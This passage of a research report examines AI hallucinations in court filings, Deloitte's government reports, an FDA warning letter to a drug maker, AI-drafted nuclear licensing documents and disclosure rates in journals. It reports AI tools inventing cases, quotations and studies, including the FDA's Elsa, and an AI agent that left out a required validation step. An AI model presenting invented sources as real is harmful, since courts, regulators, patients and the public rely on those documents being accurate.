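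The US share of Charlotin's count partly reflects easier access to American court records. Others keep national counts. In Canada, Zheng (2026) found 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached its hundredth entry in October. Lee classed 64% of the entries as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. His list includes suspected and disputed cases, so its total is not comparable with Charlotin's.

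Charlotin's quarterly counts show the fall in 2026 that Henderson reported. Robert gives them as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. Some of the fall may disappear, though, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions, and those from recent quarters have had the least time to be added. The database held 1,340 cases in late April 2026, but by November it held 1,406 from before April, calculated by subtracting the later quarters from the total.

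### What the database can and cannot show

A case enters the database only if someone notices the error, a court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision through a tip, a search or automated extraction. He includes a decision if the court discussed AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party relied on "hallucinated" material, which covers invented cases, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated law. An accusation by the other side is not enough, although he makes a few exceptions where a court considered AI use without confirming it.

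An entry in the database doesn't always mean that a court imposed a sanction, or prove that anyone used AI. The database lists the tool as "Implied" in 321 of the 587 US lawyer entries and as "Unidentified" in another 145. Some of those errors could be human carelessness that looked like a chatbot's work.

The database also gives no error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. If one AI-assisted filing in a thousand contained an invented case and lawyers submitted twice as many AI-assisted filings, the number of bad filings would double while the rate stayed the same. The number of decisions could also rise because judges were checking citations more carefully. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

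In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) cited the database in writing for the Fifth Circuit on 18 February that Charlotin had identified 239 cases of hallucination by lawyers in the United States. Elrod's wording and a footnote make clear that this figure leaves out other countries, judges and people representing themselves, so comparing it with November's total of 2,334 would wrongly suggest a tenfold rise in nine months. The closest later figure is Vaquill's 587 in October, about two and a half times as many in eight months. These two figures may not be exactly comparable either, since Vaquill counted every US entry with the word "lawyer" in the field for the party, including government lawyers and cases where a lawyer was one of several people at fault.

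### Which lawyers get caught

Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025) examines 114 US cases from the database that involved lawyers or paralegals, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. Its information on the firms comes from court records and the firms' websites. Half of the 129 firms and offices were solo practices, and another 40% had two to 25 lawyers. The filings came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, about half of which involved ChatGPT.

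Pfefferkorn did not compare these shares with small firms' share of all court filings, and notes that small and solo practices dominate the American profession. The shares therefore do not establish that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Small firms may still be at more risk, since they have fewer people to check a draft and may lack good databases, as Schwartz's firm did. Large firms make the same mistakes. According to Charlotin, the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy court in April 2026 for a motion in which the opposing firm had found invented and misquoted cases.

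Specialist legal research tools do not remove the risk. Many of them first search a collection of real documents and then have a model write an answer from the results, which should reduce fabrication. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Varun Magesh and colleagues tested such products and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Their study, published in 2025, also tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the rates should not be applied to current products.

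Court decisions show that specialist tools still produce errors, though they cannot provide a newer error rate to replace the one from that test. In *United States v. Farris*, a criminal appeal from April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the owner of the legal database Westlaw. Vaquill quotes the Sixth Circuit as warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

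### From warnings to five-figure bills

Most penalties are modest. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that about 28% of the database's cases led to warnings and 19% to fines, with most of the 51 US fines below $5,000. In Vaquill's later count of 587 US lawyer entries, 158 had a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000, and 116 had a professional sanction, such as a referral to the bar, which disciplines lawyers.

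The table shows the range for lawyers. The entries for *Lnu* and *Couvrette* come from Vaquill, those for *Mata* and *Fletcher* from the judges' orders, and the rest from Charlotin.

| Case | Error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Xiong v. Wofford*, California, May 2026 | Three invented cases | No sanction |
| *Boyle v. Kramer*, Michigan, May 2026 | One false quotation | Warning |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | 16 false quotations, five other misstatements | $2,500 |
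| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, June 2023 | Six invented cases, later filed as "copies" | $5,000; letters to the client and judges |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | AI errors that the lawyers corrected without disclosing AI use | $2,500 each; six-month suspension from that court |
| *Miller v. Regions Bank*, Alabama, May 2026 | Four false quotations | Removal from the case; six months' exclusion from that court; bar referral |
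| *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, Alabama, March 2026 | One invented case, two false quotations, three misrepresented cases | $35,603; public reprimand; removal from the case; bar referral |
| *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, Alabama, March 2026 | One invented case, one misrepresented, one overturned | $55,597; reprimand; bar referral; duty to file the order in later cases |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | Invented cases, and a correction that kept their claims | $110,204 |

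The number of errors clearly doesn't determine how much a lawyer pays, since one lawyer paid nothing for three invented cases, while a single invented case contributed to another's payment of more than $55,000. This is partly because the totals include both fines and costs orders. A fine is meant to punish, while a costs order repays the other side for its wasted work, so a long dispute with expensive opponents produces a large bill. The Alabama payment in *Heimkes* was a costs order. For most lawyers, the referral to the bar probably matters more than the payment, because it can lead to suspension. The duty to file the order in later cases also means that every new judge will know what happened.

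Courts usually just warn people who represent themselves. If someone does have to pay, the amount can be small, as with one person in Ohio who paid $100 for five invented cases. But courts can also dismiss the case entirely. In April 2026 a federal court in northern California permanently dismissed a claim against the bank Wells Fargo because of a single invented citation, according to Charlotin's entry.

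### What judges punished

In these decisions, using AI was not itself the offence. Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool", and Elrod accepted that AI can help lawyers who use it carefully. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports the closest case to an exception, in which a judge removed the lawyers on both sides after learning that both had used AI to argue.

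Courts can sanction a lawyer just for failing to check citations. The Tenth Circuit fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 and referred her to the disciplinary authorities even though she had admitted using AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). Concealment tends to make the sanction worse, as *Fletcher* shows.

The lawyer in *Fletcher* was appealing against sanctions on her own firm for suing without investigating her client's claims. Almost all the authorities in her reply brief were real, but the brief attributed invented quotations to judges. It also cited a decision as reversing a sanctions award when the decision had upheld one. When the court asked how she had checked the brief, she said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges checked the case summaries on the free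 websites she named and found none of the false quotations. Asked directly, she admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The court did not believe her and concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief. Vaquill quotes the court as saying that she would probably have faced "lesser sanctions" had she "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming".

Other judges have reasoned the same way. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *Lnu* that disclosing the AI use and apologising might have reduced the penalty. In Colorado, a lawyer found invented cases in his filing before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it.

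A false correction is a less obvious kind of concealment. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported, which the judge called a coverup. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar correction in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*. After opponents pointed out false quotations in a brief, the lawyer responsible filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. He had honestly disclosed his use of AI but still had not done the checking.

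Judges may be right to reward candour, because a lawyer who admits the errors spares others weeks of searching. However, the sanction amounts do not prove that judges do this consistently. The evasive lawyer in *Fletcher* paid $2,500 and kept her case, and the database entries for the two largest Alabama sanctions do not record how the lawyers behaved after the errors were discovered.

### Whether sanctions and disclosure orders work

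None of these counts shows that sanctions or disclosure orders reduce errors. Entries for US lawyers kept rising for more than two years after *Mata*, despite heavy publicity and the standing orders that followed. The sanctions may still have deterred some errors, because lawyers were also using AI much more and the rise might otherwise have been steeper. The apparent fall in 2026 isn't good evidence of deterrence either, because Charlotin mostly credits the technology for it.

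Individual cases give some reason for doubt. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case in the sample, including one with four in 30 days. Brinsa notes that the Delaware lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which already had a policy on AI and had given training to over 200 staff. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the court did not penalise the firm. Pfefferkorn favours more certification and compulsory training, but expects some lawyers to certify that they understand AI's faults and then file an unchecked brief.

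To test whether disclosure orders reduce fabricated citations, researchers could draw a random sample of filings from courts with and without an order, before and after the order, and check every citation. Automated citation checkers should make this affordable. Comparing only the number of decisions would be a poor test, because an order might make judges look harder, which would raise the number of decisions even if lawyers were making fewer mistakes.

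### Why courts find these errors

Unlike most regulators, courts have an opposing party with a motive to check filings, and citations that anyone can look up. Avianca's lawyers needed only two weeks to check their opponent's citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free citation-checking tools from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit.

Evidence from scientific publishing suggests that making citations public is not enough to ensure that fabricated ones are caught. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them. A reader can look up a scientific reference about as easily as a court case but, unlike an opposing lawyer, gains nothing by doing so.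 Without a similar audit of court filings, though, it is hard to know how much larger a share the courts catch.

Opposing parties can also miss fabricated citations. A party without a lawyer may not know how to check a citation, and if both sides rely on AI, perhaps neither is reading the cases. Judges can miss fabrications too. In May 2026 a California appeals court reversed a judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras*, and Charlotin's entry for the invented case cited there lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI.

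Courts are also much better at finding some errors than others. *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, a student project by Burton using the database, reports that 91% of 342 US entries up to October 2025 involved invented cases or citations. That share probably reflects what is easy to prove more than what AI gets wrong most often, since Onweller and colleagues found that working links to the wrong evidence were far more common than dead links. Elrod wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases. Someone has to read the decision to catch these errors.

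## Case reports from government, drug manufacturing and nuclear licensing

No opposing lawyer looks for mistakes in a consultant's report to a government, a drug factory's production record or an application to build a reactor. AI errors in such documents tend to come to light because an outsider happened to look or an inspector visited. The letters, press stories and inspection findings below vary in quality, but most help answer the same five questions: what AI drafted, what the writers disclosed and when, who found the errors, what changed afterwards, and who paid.

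### Deloitte's review of Australia's welfare penalties

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system behind automated penalties for people on welfare. The department wanted to know whether the software followed the law and its own policies. Deloitte charged A$440,000 and delivered a statement of assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page final report in July. In the June statement, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Deloitte accepted no duty of care to the people facing penalties, or to anyone else except the government.

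Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors after the department put the report online. According to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025), he first noticed a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university, on a subject outside her field. He had never heard of the book, and it did not exist. Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the press.

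On 22 August, a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of suspect citations by Deloitte. The list appears in correspondence the department later released. Two books attributed to Crawford did not exist, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not seem to either. Deloitte also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and for a point about software architecture, although the article criticises strict conditions on welfare.

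The worst errors concerned *Amato*, a 2019 federal court case about Australia's automated welfare debts. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations passed on the details in another released email. Deloitte had quoted Justice Davies as ruling that nobody's entitlements could lawfully be reduced on "an assumption unsupported by evidence". The court's orders contain neither the quotation nor the paragraphs Deloitte cited, 25 and 26. In three places Deloitte gave the case number of an unrelated migration case. Rudge considered these errors more serious than the invented books, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

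In a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance released, Deloitte explained that it had used AI for three jobs. Its client had approved only one of them, the analysis of the software's code. For that job, the client had assessed Deloitte's proposal covering the risks and supplied the tool. Shortly before delivery, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, to shorten an existing summary of *Amato* and to "complete and format citations" according to a style guide.

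These last two jobs, which Deloitte called "publishing related tasks", can introduce errors because a model completing a citation must supply whatever is missing. Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books. A draft may have cited a blog post without a publisher or page numbers, and the model may have added them, though Deloitte did not confirm this. Some journals' disclosure rules exempt formatting and language editing, and such rules could easily miss a use like this.

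The team's training had stressed checking all AI output against the source material. Deloitte wrote in September that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but not others. In an apology the following month, its chief executive conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

### A disclosure about the wrong use of AI

Deloitte told the Finance Department that it had informed its client of "the nature and cause of the errors". Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that this was untrue. She said Deloitte's staff had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never mentioned AI as the cause, and that the firm had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

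The published report first mentioned AI use on 3 October, when the department released a corrected version. The new passage, quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025), describes a tool chain based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and hosted by the department, which Deloitte used for "traceability and documentation gaps". This was the approved tool for the code analysis. Deloitte's accompanying letter listed no new passage about the chatbots that had shortened the court case and completed the citations.

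Many people took the passage disclosing AI use as an admission about the errors. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, correctly wrote that the revised report disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, but this does not explain the invented books. Anyone who used the disclosure to decide what to check would have checked the code analysis and skipped the footnotes. A disclosure therefore has to cover every task, including the small final ones, which are the easiest to forget.

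The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations did not fully disclose the changes either. The notice on its web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", although Deloitte had also rewritten the summary of the court case. The department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections.

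### Whether the findings survived

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. This is plausible for the technical parts, since a law professor's book has no bearing on whether code follows a policy. It is less convincing for the legal parts, which rely on a court's words as evidence.

In PQ Magazine's *AI errors 'star' in Deloitte report*, Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because they rested on "a flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology". The methodology was originally undisclosed to the public, but the department had agreed to the AI code analysis. Rudge makes a stronger argument in *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, where he points out that Deloitte replaced each invented reference with five or more new ones. If the writers had taken a claim from a source,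 they should have been able to correct the reference by citing that source. Replacing it with several new ones suggests that someone wrote the claim first and looked for support later.

That doesn't make the claims false, and people wrote reports this way long before chatbots. But only Deloitte checked the findings. The firm called its review independent, though its own chief risk officer directed it. An outside lawyer and an outside programmer could have settled much of the argument by redoing a sample of the work.

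Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of its A$440,000 fee. Greens senator Barbara Pocock wanted the whole fee repaid. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Finance Department told a Senate hearing that it learned of the errors from the media.

### Deloitte in Newfoundland, Perth and Wellington

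The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page report on its health services, which the government released in May 2025. The report advised the province, which was short of nurses and doctors, on matters such as virtual care and incentives for staff to stay. In November the *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report cited papers that did not exist and credited real researchers with work they had not done, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). The report attributed one nonexistent paper to the nursing academic Gail Tomblin Murphy and six co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with.

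Deloitte Canada replied that AI had not written the report and that staff had "selectively used" AI to support a few research citations. It promised corrections and stood by its recommendations. This defence is harder to accept than the Australian one, because the report drew on some of the invented papers for its cost-effectiveness analyses. If a made-up paper is the source for how many nurses a bonus persuades to stay, someone has to find a real source for that number or drop it, and either could change which policy looks like better value. By late November 2025 nobody had announced a refund.

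In both of these cases Deloitte admitted using AI only after outsiders had found the errors. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Western Australian case in which Deloitte disclosed its AI use from the start. Deloitte stated in its A$166,000 study of a plan to merge three universities in Perth that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread. The study still cited sources that did not exist.

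A Reddit post drew attention to the errors in October 2026. According to Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026), the state government ordered changes after "internet sleuths" identified errors. Deloitte called them minor. *Guardian Australia* then checked the appendix and found incorrect sums, including two costs totalling A$659 million that were listed as A$399 million. The state asked for a quick refund but repeated an assurance that the errors did not change the modelling or the findings.

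The Perth notice was better than the one in the corrected welfare report because it disclosed that AI had helped with the research, which is where the invented references came from. It may have prompted the Reddit user to look, though nobody has reported that. But it did not lead Deloitte to check the references. It also gave readers no reason to add up the figures in the appendix, though nobody has shown that AI caused the errors there.

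The same uncertainty applies to a Deloitte report for the city council in Wellington, New Zealand, which cost $435,000 and claimed that the council had 330 too many staff. Deloitte had double-counted, confusing current employees with vacant posts. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026), Mayor Andrew Little said on the radio that AI had written a significant amount of the report. Even if he is right, a person could have made the same mistake in a spreadsheet. The error affected the report's main finding, and even a thorough check of the references would have missed it.

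### Governments' own documents

Governments have also published invented sources in reports they produced without consultants. In May 2025 the "Make America Healthy Again" commission, led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., issued a report on children's health with more than 500 citations. The commission had not disclosed any use of AI. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and posted a corrected version. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases in which AI errors have embarrassed governments, including South Africa's.

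Kennedy's department had a smaller but more damaging case a year later. In June 2026 it changed the grant conditions for a programme to prevent teenage pregnancy, requiring every recipient to teach "body literacy", which it described as an understanding of how a healthy body functions. The funding notices supported the idea with seven citations.

Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and charities that sued, looked up all seven articles, and Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) gives her results. Two of the articles did not exist. Three listed real authors but named journals that had never published the articles, and their titles were close to those of real articles elsewhere. The real articles gave the department little support. One, cited for a claim about teenagers' sexual decisions, was a study of infection rates among adults with multiple partners.

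Judge Christopher Cooper wrote in August that such references are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". His suspicion is reasonable, but the remark is not a finding that anyone used AI. An honest answer from the department would be more useful than this inference.

These references mattered because Congress had reserved three quarters of the programme's money for approaches "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the department admitted in its notice that body literacy standards hardly existed anywhere in the country. Crosscheck concludes that the department needed research that did not exist, and that the citations took its place. If an official did ask a model for studies to support a decision already made, the request resembled Steven Schwartz's in *Mata*. A model is most likely to invent something when it is asked for this kind of support and none exists.

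Talmor was representing a client in a lawsuit, so this case is more like the court filings than the other government documents. Without the lawsuit, organisations would have had to redesign their teaching to fit five bad references or give up the money.

### Purolea Cosmetics Lab and the missing review

In October 2025, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The agency described their findings in a warning letter dated 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026).

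The company told the inspectors that it had used AI agents to write specifications, procedures, and master production and control records. Specifications set the limits a product must meet, such as strength and purity limits. Procedures tell staff how to do each job. Master production and control records contain the formula and instructions that workers follow for every batch. An error in one of these documents can affect everything the factory makes.

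US rules require drug manufacturers to have a quality control unit with the authority to stop a bad product. One of these rules, 21 CFR 211.22(c), makes the unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The rule is decades older than language models, but the FDA applied it directly to Purolea's use of AI. The FDA said that a company that uses AI to create documents must review them to make sure that they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules, which Purolea had not done. Like Florida's rule for court filings, this one doesn't depend on the use of AI, and procedures copied from a textbook without review would also have broken it.

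Purolea had also skipped process validation. Before selling a drug, a manufacturer has to show that its process reliably produces what the specification describes, for instance by making several batches and testing samples from each. When the inspectors raised the omission, the company replied that it had not known validation was required because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

This is a damaging omission. Someone could read every procedure the agent wrote and find nothing wrong with any sentence. Only a person who knew the rules or checked the documents against them would notice that a whole step was missing.

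Purolea lacked somebody competent to check the text its AI agent produced. Disclosure had nothing to do with the violation, since the company told the inspectors about the AI and the FDA did not accuse it of hiding anything. A label on each procedure disclosing the use of AI would not have helped either, because the people relying on those documents before the inspection were the company's own staff, and whoever ran the agent already knew where the text had come from.

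If Purolea starts making drugs again, the FDA requires "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. This covers advice, such as whether a test is necessary, as well as finished documents. But someone with the authority to approve a document may lack the knowledge to judge it. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, said that nobody at the company knew enough to see that the AI was wrong. If the same people had signed every page, Purolea would have had a record of human review but still no process validation. The FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, which would help more than sign-off alone.

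Richardson thinks the FDA does not object to AI drafting as such, and the letter supports her. She also called the documents "completely inaccurate", which goes further than the letter. The FDA listed no errors in them, so the public evidence shows that nobody reviewed the drafts, but not how bad they were.

Blaming AI for the state of the factory would also be unfair. Inspectors found insects and filth, and the company released products without testing them for harmful microbes. It also did not properly test ingredients at risk of a contaminant that has killed people in other countries. A company run this way might have skipped validation even without a chatbot.

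Purolea stopped making drugs. The FDA's letter warned of possible seizure and an injunction but imposed no fine. The agency also asked for data showing that products still on the market and within their expiry dates met their specifications. Until the company supplied the data, customers bore the risk that those products did not meet them.

### AI-drafted documents for nuclear licences

An application to build or operate a nuclear plant can be thousands of pages long. Its central document is the safety analysis report, which describes the plant, analyses what could go wrong and argues that the design would keep the plant safe. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre for nuclear energy, announced that it would work with Microsoft on AI that drafts these engineering and safety analysis reports. The tool collects material from existing technical documents and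 assembles it in the form an application requires. People are then meant to review and refine the draft.

Much of the text in a nuclear license application describes standard equipment or repeats earlier applications. Using AI to assemble it could give engineers more time for the analysis, and engineers who copy the text by hand make mistakes too. US nuclear rules have long required the information in an application to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", so the applicant is still responsible for any errors the software introduces.

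Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, specialists in safety-critical systems, objected to such projects in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report the AI Now Institute published in November 2025. They argue that licensing is a process of working out whether a plant is safe, and that the documents only record that process. Engineers find problems while writing because they have to explain why each hazard is under control. A tool that drafts the documents could therefore remove some of the safety work, as Bloomfield's point about struggle also suggests.

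How much that matters depends on which parts the tool drafts. Describing a standard pump for the tenth time takes little thought. But assembling text is hard to keep separate from analysis. Suppose a new reactor has the same type of cooling pump as an older one but runs it at a higher temperature, and a model fills the section on pump failure with text from the older application. The quotation is exact and the failure rate is in the cited document, but the rate does not apply at the new temperature. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same pattern in papers by AI agents.

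A promise of human review is not enough, because it does not specify what the reviewer will do. An engineer who only compares the draft with its sources would confirm the pump's failure rate and miss the error. Recalculating the rate for the new temperature would catch it, but that takes nearly as long as doing the analysis from scratch, which defeats the tool's purpose of saving time. A useful commitment would specify which sections engineers must derive again independently and require a record of who did it.

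The announcement describes a plan, so it cannot show how well any of this works. The closest test is *HARNESS*, whose hazard reports were more accurate than complete. Completeness is harder for a reviewer to judge than accuracy, as Purolea's missing validation shows.

### Elsa, the FDA's own assistant

Regulators also use language models. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an assistant called Elsa to help them read, write and summarise. The agency said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and to identify factories for inspection. The next month, current and former employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. The FDA's head of AI accepted that Elsa could hallucinate like other language models, and the agency's leaders pointed out that staff did not have to use it.

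These were employees' accounts rather than measurements, and Elsa may have improved since. The FDA's use of it still matters because the agency is the intended reader of drug companies' documents. If a company's model leaves out a failed test, a reviewer who reads the original data might notice. A reviewer who works from a model's summary of the submission is less likely to, and this second model may leave out something else.

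The FDA's demand on Purolea would be a sensible rule for the agency too. Under it, a named reviewer would check the underlying material before clearing any Elsa output that affects a decision. Companies and patients cannot see how a reviewer reached a view, so they have an interest in knowing whether this check happens. A company can appeal if the FDA wrongly rejects its drug, but nobody is likely to appeal a wrongful approval.

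### The cases side by side

| Case | What AI did | Disclosure | Who found the errors | What changed | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian welfare review | Code analysis; shortened a court case; completed citations | To readers only in the corrected version, and only for the code analysis | Chris Rudge | References and case summary, then more corrections in 2026 | Deloitte repaid A$97,587 of A$440,000 |
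| Newfoundland health report | Supported some citations, according to Deloitte | After the errors came out | The *Independent* | Deloitte promised new citations | No refund announced by November 2025 |
| Perth university study | Research, summaries, proofreading | In the original | Reddit users; *Guardian Australia* | Deloitte to correct and reissue | State seeking a refund of the A$166,000 fee |
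| US teenage pregnancy notices | Unknown; a judge suspected AI citations | None reported | The plaintiffs' lawyer | Case still open in September 2026 | The plaintiffs had to go to court |
| Purolea | Specifications, procedures, production records | To inspectors | FDA inspectors | Production stopped | The company lost its drug business |

The organisation's own review did not catch the published errors in any of these cases. That is partly true by definition, because an error that a colleague catches before publication never becomes a case. Deloitte's staff corrected some of the AI's mistakes in the welfare review, and other firms may catch nearly all of theirs.

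### From single cases to rates

A single well-documented case can prove that a failure happens and show how. The Australian letters show that AI can damage a report in the last hours of formatting, after the client has carefully approved a different use of AI. The Perth study shows that disclosing AI use is not enough to keep invented references out. The Purolea case shows that a company can follow a model's advice without knowing what to ask it.

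Like Charlotin's database, these cases don't show how often any of this happens. Deloitte's repeated appearance doesn't show that it is worse than its rivals, because governments publish many of its reports and journalists had a reason to check the next one after the first scandal. Stanciuc notes that KPMG and PwC had similar problems in 2026. To estimate the rate, a government could take a random sample of the reports it paid for in a year, ask the consultants how they used AI, and have outsiders check the references and redo some of the calculations.

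A rate based on public cases would also be misleading about which errors are common, because some errors are much easier to find than others. Rudge needed only a moment to doubt a book by a colleague, and Talmor could look up seven articles in an afternoon. If the cold store assessment assumed that leaking ammonia would rise and drift away from the staff entrance, it might be dangerously wrong, because cold ammonia can form a heavy cloud that stays near the ground. A search engine would not reveal that error, and finding it would take someone who knows how ammonia behaves and has seen where the entrance is.

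Such an error might never be discovered unless there was a leak. Investigators would then look at valves, alarms and training, and might not ask whether a model had written the paragraph about the entrance. Even if they did ask, they would struggle to find out without a saved draft. The lack of well-known accidents caused by AI-drafted hazard analysis is therefore weak evidence that the analysis is good.

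Invented references have also been a useful, if accidental, warning of other errors. In Perth, the sums were checked after complaints about the references. Charlotin partly credits better models for the fall in invented court citations, and consultants' reports may well improve in the same way. Readers would then have much less reason to suspect a report with perfect references and a A$260 million error in its appendix.

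## Studies of how often researchers disclose AI use

Scientific journals provide the largest test so far of whether disclosure rules work. Thousands of journals have adopted such rules since 2023, and anyone with access to the papers can check them for disclosures, which isn't possible with drug factory records or most consultants' reports. In most fields, very few papers disclose AI use, but the number depends heavily on where and how the journal asks.

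### Seventy-six disclosures in 75,000 papers

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, about 70% of them had a policy on AI use: 3,556 required authors to disclose it, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure. The other 1,529 had no policy. He and Bu also estimated AI use in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. It rose steeply from 2023, and its growth did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy.

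He and Bu describe this as a failure of the policies, but nearly all the policies ask authors to disclose AI use, not to avoid it. If every author at a journal used AI and said so, the policy would be working as intended. He and Bu partly accept this, writing that preventing AI use may not be the policies' true objective.

They searched the full text of 164,579 papers for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. Software picked out passages that mentioned AI tools or their use, and a language model separated real disclosures from research about AI. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023, 76 (about 0.1%) had a disclosure.

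Two thirds of those 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. Since about 70% of the journals had one, the policies don't seem to have increased disclosure much either. The comparison is rough, because 76 is a small number and some journals publish more papers than others. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported that disclosure rates did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy, but the test He and Bu reported compared AI use, not disclosure.

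The count also has limitations. He and Bu did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some authors may have submitted their papers before the policy existed. Papers from open-access publishers are overrepresented in the sample because they were easier to download. If an author disclosed AI use only on a submission form, the published paper would not show it.

### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

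Language models use some words more often than people do, so a sudden rise in those words suggests that more authors are using models. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, reports that the word "additionally" appeared in 13.8% of papers in 2016 and 14.2% in 2017, a relative rise of about 3%. That share never grew by more than 9% in a year up to 2022, but it grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

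Gray turns such jumps into an estimate by taking the fastest yearly growth before ChatGPT, assuming it continued for two more years, and counting the papers above that projection. For papers containing at least two of eight marker words, such as "crucial" and "pivotal", the projection for 2024 was 848,699 and the actual number was 1,580,170. The surplus of 731,471 is 12.2% of all papers that year. Gray ran the same calculation on "red", "blue" and "yellow", which there is no obvious reason to expect more often in model-written text, and found almost no surplus.

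He and Bu's main method comes from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. It treats the abstracts from a given month as a mixture of human and AI text, and asks what mixture would produce the observed words. Suppose, with invented figures, that "crucial" appears in 10% of human-written abstracts and 40% of AI-written ones. If a fraction *a* of the abstracts is AI-written, the word should appear in this share of them:

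0.10 × (1 − *a*) + 0.40 × *a*

If the adjective actually appears in 16% of the abstracts, then *a*, the fraction written by AI, is 0.2. He and Bu used all the adjectives at once and chose the value of *a* that made the observed frequencies most likely.

The same figures show why the method can't identify individual papers. Out of 100 abstracts, 20 are AI-written, and eight of those contain "crucial". Eight of the 80 human-written abstracts contain it too, so an abstract with the word is as likely to come from a person as from a model. The group estimate can still be right because it doesn't depend on classifying individual abstracts.

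Text-based estimates of a group's AI use can be wrong if people's own writing changes or if the group has an unusual style. He and Bu warn that formulaic technical prose and the English of non-native speakers can look like AI text. Authors also adapt their wording. According to Gray, several well-known markers of AI text stopped spreading in spring 2024, just after researchers had publicised them, while less famous marker words kept becoming more common.

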